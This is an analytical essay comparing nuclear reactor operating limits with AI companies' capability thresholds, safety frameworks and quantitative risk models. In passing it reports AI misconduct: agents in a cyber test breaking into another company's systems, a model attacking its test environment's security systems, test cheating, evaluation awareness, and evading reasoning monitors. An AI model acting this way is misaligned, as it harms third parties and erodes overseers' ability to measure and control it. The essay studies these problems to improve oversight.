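A defender of the system can fairly reply that these are three cases from many thousands of reactor-years. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design under weak regulation, so the accident provides little evidence about American specifications. At Three Mile Island the containment held and very little radioactivity got out, and at Davis-Besse nobody was hurt. For decades, operators elsewhere have found broken pumps and diesel generators, repaired them within the allowed time, and shut down the reactor when they could not.

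This record shows that companies can follow detailed rules with short deadlines for decades and still sell electricity, which was not obvious in 1968. Mann's review also found that operators shut down when the specifications require it.

The operating record is weak evidence of how safe the limits make a plant. Water-cooled power reactors in the United States have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If meltdowns occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 160,000 reactor-years to one per 700. That range includes both excellent and alarming rates. The rate has also probably changed since 1979, so the real uncertainty is wider.

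Even with a more precise rate, we could not tell how much of the safety record is due to the specifications. The same plants also have containments, trained crews, resident inspectors and automatic trips, and nobody has run a comparable group of reactors without operating limits. The limits also cannot prevent some accidents, because operators can maintain every condition that the safety analysis assumes and still face an accident that it left out. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the operating reactors shut down properly when the earthquake struck, but a tsunami much higher than the plant was designed for then flooded the backup power.

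The accident record also omits breaches that nobody discovers. Until March 2002, Davis-Besse would have counted as a plant that kept its leakage within limits, and its record would have looked better with each year the corrosion went undiscovered. A more useful measure of a limit would be how often closer inspections find breaches that routine checks missed. The task force's working notes contain one entry of this kind, which records that all the plants of Davis-Besse's make had leaked through the coolant boundary.

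## What do AI red lines say today?

The best-known AI red lines are short prohibitions that scientists and campaigners want governments to adopt. AI companies have also published longer policies with thresholds for their own models. Few of these documents set numerical limits, and the developer whose threshold is closest to numerical has struggled to tell whether its models have reached it.

### Proposals for governments

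In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement with five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four red lines.

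The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the signatures of more than 200 prominent people. It urges governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but leaves the choice of lines to them. The organisers' examples include uses of AI, such as putting it in charge of nuclear weapons, and behaviours, such as copying itself without permission. A ban on a use is easier to apply, at least in principle, because an inspector only has to find out what people have connected the system to, whereas a ban on a behaviour or an ability requires a test of the system itself.

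Nobody could apply words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" without such a test and a value to compare the result with. This is less of a problem than it seems, because American nuclear law is just as vague and leaves the numbers to the technical specifications. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, so their frontier safety frameworks are the natural place to look for these details.

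### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It has four capability thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. The lower of these two covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. The higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences as bad as COVID-19's. A third threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

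The threshold for automated research and development (R&D) comes closest to a number. Anthropic's models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress that is twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

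Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold scale-up. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

scale-up at twice the pace = 9 × 9 = 9² = 81

At *p* times the baseline pace, the scale-up is 9 to the power *p*.

Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that the doubling referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, since doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

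### Which side of two?

The threshold soon became hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, that is a 76-fold scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

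METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also made a broader estimate, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports as a pace of about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On the ninefold baseline, that range corresponds to a 17-fold to 729-fold scale-up in a year. If the range stayed proportionally as wide, its upper end would fall below 2 only when the central estimate was below about 1.3. An engineer who treated 2 as a safety limit would therefore put the trip setpoint at about 1.3.

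Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models the company had tested and a capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the buffer should be. A reactor engineer unsure how large a margin should be would normally widen it, as the NRC did for the fuel design with too few independent tests.

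On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the R&D threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. There it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the filing was about where the company's research is heading and the safety document was about a single model.

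Acting on a forecast makes sense because, by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research that caused it is already finished. Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. A reactor's trip setpoint is early for the same reason. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they cannot see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it.

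Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans to test its models' tendencies systematically, and wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. The policy sets no dates for these plans.

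Anthropic must also have an outside expert review a risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's November determination didn't name a model, so it seems unclear whether this duty now applies. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, the operating mode makes clear which requirements apply.

### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

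OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. In May 2026 the company published a separate document about its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

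GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, which usually means that test material has leaked into a model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

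Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that started when the browser opened a file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra was Critical. The conclusion looks sound, but the company did not say what score would have marked the boundary or how many systems count as "many". That made little difference for a model this strong, but a weaker model that broke into two out of ten protected systems would be much harder to classify.

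OpenAI began to act before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, it announced a broad release with stronger protections in its *Safety overview* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially had access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

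Twenty-seven days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work, but its framework set no minimum or maximum length for this period. The company released Astra when it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI does have one definite deadline, in a monitoring procedure described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch its stronger models during training and tests that involve tools. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they send an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

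This is much closer to an LCO than anything in the definition of Critical, because it has a trigger, a required action and a completion time, and uncertainty leads to a stop. OpenAI introduced it after agents running a cyber test had broken into another company's systems. The incident also led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks. In August, the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring such safeguards together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

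### The same questions for each

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of these levels if it would give attackers with low to medium resources enough help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs early warning tests, each with an alert threshold meant to be triggered before a model reaches the level. These thresholds are like trip setpoints, but the framework does not state their values.

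The table compares one threshold from each company with the rule for a broken diesel generator in the NRC's template.

| Question | Diesel generator LCO | Anthropic: automated R&D | OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Google DeepMind: weapons uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Whether the diesel starts and carries its load | Ability to replace research staff, or the pace of AI progress | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, or to plan and carry out new attacks | Help given to attackers with low to medium resources |
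| At what value? | Minimum voltage and frequency within 10 seconds; 4,500 to 5,000 kilowatts for an hour | All research staff, at a cost within a factor of five; or twice the baseline pace | "Many" protected systems | "Severe" additional harm |
| By which test? | Tests listed in the specifications | No fixed test | Benchmarks and expert trials, with no stated pass mark | Early warning tests that the company chooses |
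| How often? | Every 31 days for an ordinary start, 184 days for a fast one | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | With each major new model | Regularly |
| What action follows? | Repair it or shut down | Security projects, logging, tests of model behaviour | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | A response plan, and a safety case before release |
| By what deadline? | 72 hours to repair, then 12 hours to reach hot shutdown | None for the safeguards; 30 days to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model | None | None |
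| Which state counts as safe? | Hot shutdown | None for the company alone; for the industry, a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case that the company has approved |

The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because a diesel generator is a safeguard, and testing whether it starts is easier than finding out everything a model can do. Core reactivity might be a fairer comparison for a model's abilities, but even that has a numerical tolerance and a deadline.

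The missing safe state is probably the hardest gap to close. Reactor operators know to shut down, but AI developers don't agree on an equivalent. OpenAI treated pausing as the cautious choice when its monitoring looked inadequate. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. In 2026, it withdrew an earlier commitment to pause. Even after a model stops running, someone could still steal its weights.

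### What a model can do and whether to release it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes thresholds for enabling capabilities from thresholds for acceptable deployment. An enabling capability is one that could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. A deployment threshold concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and so whether the developer may release the model.

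OpenAI judged Astra acceptable to deploy even though it had crossed an enabling capability threshold. All three AI thresholds in the table concern capabilities or their effects before safeguards. The companies describe these thresholds in some detail but say much less about what would make a deployment unacceptable.

OpenAI did publish some evidence about Astra's safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

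These are large improvements, but Astra is more dangerous than Sol if someone gets past its safeguards, so a refusal rate that was good enough for Sol might not be good enough for Astra. OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the refusals, so 91.5% is not the overall prevention rate, but the company did not say what rate would have stopped it from releasing Astra.

The international proposals tend not to make this distinction. Read literally, the Beijing statement prohibits any system that is *able* to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, and Astra has probably crossed that line. OpenAI could reply that its safeguards stop people from using the ability. A government that adopted the Beijing wording would need to decide whether it bans every model with this ability or only those without adequate safeguards.

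### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports the most detailed grading of these policies. It assesses the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on established risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

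The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company quantified how much risk it would tolerate, specified capability thresholds at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for risks that nobody had yet identified.

A low score means that a framework leaves things out, but a company may do more or less than it has written down, so the score doesn't show that the company is careless. The criteria come from industries with mature methods for calculating risk, so a framework that relies on judgement will score badly even if the judgement is good. The study also predates Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

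A company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practice for each criterion from the twelve existing frameworks. Immature science can't explain the gap between 35% and 52%, because at least one company already follows each of these practices. Some of the remaining 48% may be out of reach for now.

### Why developers rely on judgement

Developers have reasons for avoiding precise wording, and Anthropic has explained its own most fully. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, because a model that answers questions well may be of little practical help in a laboratory. Anthropic supported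 a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

Precise rules can also be wrong. Anthropic's first policy called for much stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company decided that these abilities didn't justify such safeguards and should prompt further testing instead. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its best tests changed often and a fixed set might miss new dangers. For future models, it no longer lists the required controls, an approach it found "overly rigid", and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make.

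Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

Developers often act when they can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic has added safeguards on this basis, and so did OpenAI on 7 August. Similarly, nuclear operators must eventually treat untested equipment as broken. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and developers do not need to locate the threshold exactly.

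A capability threshold works less well as models improve. In February 2026, writing about an earlier version of its R&D threshold, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had decided to write sabotage risk reports for all its significantly stronger models instead of relying only on those assessments. Once a developer can't rule out a threshold for any of its new models, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

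Critics object that developers have also been vague about things they could specify. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentator complained that the 2025 version did not detail the capability tests and that OpenAI had yet to specify its responses to the Critical thresholds. OpenAI was still working out some of those responses when Astra arrived in August 2026.

The critics seem right about the responses. Nobody knows how to measure a model's danger precisely, which is a good reason for a vague threshold but not for the lack of a deadline to strengthen safeguards once a developer decides it can't rule out that a model has crossed that threshold. A deadline can be set by judgement, as the 72-hour limit for a broken diesel generator was, and OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for an unexplained alarm.

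A definite rule also makes it possible to notice a breach. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late to do the tests better, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well have been the right change, and nuclear plants lengthen their test intervals too. But Anthropic could report the delay only because its policy set a specific interval. If the policy had required tests "regularly", even a three-month delay would not have broken it.

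## Can a limit be derived from the hazard an AI model poses?

The pressure and boiling limits both protect a barrier whose strength engineers have tested. No such barrier stands between an AI model's abilities and the harm they could do, so a limit on the hazard has to start from the harm and work back to something a developer can measure. That takes five steps:

1. State how much harm is tolerable.
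2. Describe a threat scenario, meaning the events that would lead to the harm.
3. Estimate how much the model adds to the likelihood or size of that harm.
4. Find a capability test whose scores track this effect.
5. Set a limit on the score, with a margin for error.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government will let a new model add at most $1 billion a year to the expected damage from one kind of cybercrime. Analysts estimate that a model of a certain ability would lead to 100,000 extra attacks a year, and that 1% of them would succeed, at an average cost of $1 million each:

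100,000 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $1 billion

If models of that ability score 80 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill, the limit is 80 minus a margin. The figures are much harder to find than those for the boiling calculation, although the arithmetic is easier.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a similar derivation. A company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build risk models, which trace how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use them to find the abilities at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. Those abilities become the capability threshold. Developers would base most of their decisions on the capability threshold because they can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

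Most industries compare each risk estimate directly with a threshold. Koessler and colleagues mention American nuclear regulation as an exception, because the NRC uses its safety goals to help decide which general requirements plants need. They propose a similar indirect role for risk thresholds in AI.

One advantage is that very different dangers can be measured in the same unit. A limit for cyberattacks and a limit for biological weapons could then reflect the same tolerance for harm, which is unlikely if a company sets each by intuition. Setting the threshold in advance also stops a company from seeing the results and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. But a company that can't move the threshold may be tempted to lower its risk estimate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that a company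 might underestimate its risks unintentionally. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate.

In other industries, the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. This difference is about values, so a legislature could settle it by choosing a tolerance. California's law on frontier AI sets only the severity, not the likelihood. It treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

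OpenAI also defines severe harm, which it sets at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to this definition. OpenAI has therefore stated the harm that a derivation would start from and the thresholds it would end with, but little of the reasoning that would connect them.

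Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. Arithmetic can partly establish how unreliable an estimate can be before it stops being useful.

### What a factor of ten does to a limit

In the earlier invented example, the analysts might know each of the three figures only to within a factor of 10 either way, with 90% confidence. The number of extra attacks could then be anywhere from 10,000 to a million, the chance of success from 0.1% to 10%, and the cost from $100,000 to $10 million. If the three errors are also independent and lognormal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

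A factor of 10 is one unit on that scale. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, just as they do for the instruments that trip a reactor:

√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73

10^1.73 ≈ 54

The 90% interval for the damage therefore runs from $18.5 million to $54 billion a year, a factor of about 2,900. The average, about $19 billion, is much higher than the central estimate because rare high values raise it.

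Five percent of values lie above the top of a 90% interval, so to be 95% sure that the damage stays below $1 billion, the analysts would need a central estimate 54 times lower, or about $19 million. The equivalent margin for the hottest fuel rod in a Westinghouse reactor is a factor of 1.17.

Suppose the estimated damage grows tenfold for every 20 points on the test. A factor of 54 then corresponds to about 35 points, so the limit falls from 80 to 45. A 17% margin would have lowered it by little more than one point.

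| What the analysts know | Combined error either way | Limit on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The damage to within 17%, like the boiling limit | 1.17 | 79 |
| Each figure to within a factor of 2 | 3.3 | 70 |
| Each figure to within a factor of 3 | 6.7 | 63 |
| Each figure to within a factor of 10 | 54 | 45 |
| The same, but all three errors go the same way | 1,000 | 20 |

Thirty-five points is a large difference on a real test. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least 55% by October. A developer who lowered a limit by 35 points would have had to act more than half a year earlier. If the central estimate was right, most of the models caught by the lower limit would have been well within the tolerable risk. The estimate could also be too low, and the dangerous score could be 115, which is above the test's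 maximum of 100.

### Attempts to fill in the figures

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, aims to make it possible to say that if a model scores above a certain value, the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence. A regulator could turn such a claim directly into a limit.

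*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages worked. The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers got no real help from AI.

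The researchers then connected the factors to test scores. Nine cybersecurity experts were given a series of test tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. For ransomware attacks on small companies alone, each expert made 50 estimates, giving a range and a level of confidence for each. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. This took so long that the researchers used an AI model to simulate five experts for the thousands of estimates in the other scenarios. A computer simulation then drew random values from these ranges to find the spread of possible damage.

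The AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop occurred because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values. Since the way they stated their uncertainty affected these results, the other numbers should be treated with caution too.

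In the small-company scenario, human and simulated experts agreed on the chances of success to within 6% on average. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could put the two groups' estimates of the added risk more than tenfold apart.

The human experts also disagreed more about these quantities as the test tasks got harder, and the spread of the total risk widened in almost every scenario as the assumed AI became more capable. So the method's estimates are least certain for the models where a limit matters most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing them shows experts exactly where they disagree. This is useful because two people can both call a risk "significant" and mean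 very different things. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's researchers also say they aren't sure whether splitting a risk into so many small estimates improves the total.

A factor of 10 per figure looks somewhat pessimistic for cybercrime, then, but not absurd. It may be optimistic for dangers with less data.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) aim for less precision in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They start from a systematic list of hazards, which they find by examining a model's abilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. They then place the result in a ten-level table of bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands reflect the uncertainty better, but in the example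 above, a band covering one order of magnitude would be 20 points wide, too wide to help choose between a limit of 60 and a limit of 70.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are maps of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. The evidence can include incidents, expert trials and test scores, and the map shows which estimates depend on which. But analysts still have to supply the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with SaferAI's after a workshop with 22 experts, and their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, lists validation as an open question for both. They also explain that the nuclear method, probabilistic risk assessment, doesn't transfer easily because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. That is much harder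 for a general-purpose system that people use in all sorts of settings.

### A limit without a harm estimate

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) came closest to a usable number in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by leaving the harm estimate out of the limit.

They did make an estimate. They began with the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. To bring this down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to

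1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of what public release would give them. With the lowest baseline, the addition would still be about $14 billion, so Anterola and colleagues are confident that public access exceeds $1 billion.

That confidence seems a little too high. Apart from the baseline, most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, as they acknowledge. They fitted the figures for individual kinds of attack to add up to the $500 billion. About 73% of the added damage comes from routine crime such as phishing. Defenders use AI against such crime too, but the main calculation doesn't include any benefit from this. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of that part, the total added damage would fall to $30.7 billion. The $1 billion comparison is also loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident and the researchers' figure covers a year of mostly small incidents.

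They base the limit itself on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps by itself within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done this. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 did it in two out of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six. The researchers argue that the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding matters whatever the damage in dollars turns out to be.

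Like the boiling limit, this involves no estimate of casualties, and the simulated network is roughly equivalent to the electrically heated rods. Stopping there avoids the most uncertain links in the chain, but nobody can then say how much harm the limit prevents, or whether a model that falls one step short is safe.

The statistics need more work, however, because one lucky run would be enough to trigger the proposed rule, which is supposed to prevent that. The rule applies when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the type of interval proposed, a single success always lifts the lower end above zero.

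Missing a capable model is the more dangerous mistake. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row. The same calculation gives the 59 computer runs used to analyze a broken coolant pipe. Fifty-nine attempts seem feasible for a company about to release a frontier model.

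The same researchers tried to derive a limit for biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a number. Existing tests mostly cover what a model knows, and there are few agreed tests of how much it helps with practical work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. For cyberattacks, Anthropic could at least adopt a definite test result as a trigger, but for biology it would have to invent most of the figures. An invented number could be worse than an honest description because people would trust it more.

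### How good an instrument is a capability test?

Even a perfect account of how a model's capabilities lead to harm would be of little use if developers couldn't measure those capabilities. Technicians know a pressure gauge's error and can correct for it, but capability tests have several kinds of error that nobody knows how to quantify.

Some tests miss abilities because the testers did not try hard enough. On the 32-step network, giving models ten times the computing budget improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A limit therefore has to state the computing budget, as Anterola and colleagues recommend, but an attacker with more money can exceed it. Repeating a test can also change the result. Britain's AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and later reported six of ten, although with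 so few attempts, chance could explain the difference.

A score can also be too high. METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during tests and found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). A model that finds the answer key shows some ability, but not the ability the test was meant to measure.

The worst case would be a model that recognises a test and does badly on purpose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. This does not show that Astra hid any abilities. But developers can no longer assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, as plant operators can assume of a pressure gauge.

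METR's review of GPT-5 also looked for deliberate underperformance and judged it unlikely. This finding was useful evidence in 2025, but it depended on reading the model's reasoning. In some tests, Astra was better at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning. A larger margin would not easily fix this, because nobody knows how large the error might be.

Tests also stop being useful as models improve. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench partly because the best models were still far from solving all of it. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected it because the top score was about 93%. A regulator that had defined a limit using Cybench in December 2025 would have needed a new test within about seven months, and would then have had to work out which score on the new test corresponded to the old limit.

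METR tries to avoid this problem by measuring an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. The scale has no maximum, but a model can still exhaust the tasks used to measure it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. METR has since added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that measuring them was getting harder.

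The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily at other lengths. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. If a regulator set a limit at half the dangerous horizon, the safety margin would be almost nothing where difficulty is nearly flat and large where it rises steadily.

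A horizon measured on a test may also fail to predict performance on work outside it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared test-based horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. His test-based figures are estimates from another index, so the true gap could be smaller. But if test scores can differ this much from results inside the companies that make the models, they are unlikely to predict criminals' results any better.

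### Attackers and missing accidents

Attackers respond to new defences, to the police and to each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists this as a difference between AI and industries such as aviation, where most analysis concerns accidents. A pump's failure rate, for example, does not change because somebody has analysed it. The paper also points out that nuclear risk estimates often start from records of component failures, whereas numerical estimates for AI usually come from expert opinion.

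Such estimates can quickly become outdated. In cybercrime, for example, Murray and colleagues describe a ransomware group that used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, and now often only steals it. Ransom payments also vary greatly from year to year. Criminals publish little about their failures, so even the success rate without AI is partly guesswork. A risk model of this kind needs to be replaced regularly, and any limit derived from it would too.

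The risk a model adds also depends on which other models are available. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, a new one may add very little risk. A reactor operator, by contrast, can never subtract the risk from a neighboring reactor. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every AI company discounts its own model's risk to account for models it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

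Then there is the shortage of accidents. Murray and colleagues note that few recorded harms can be traced directly to AI, which makes risk models hard to validate. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks does at least put an upper bound on the rate. The bound is weak, though. If some kind of attack has not happened in 20 years, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about

3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 per year

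or one every seven years. To show by experience alone that the rate was below one in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years without an attack. American reactors have accumulated thousands of reactor-years because many similar plants ran side by side for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and 20 quiet years before a model existed say little about the years after it.

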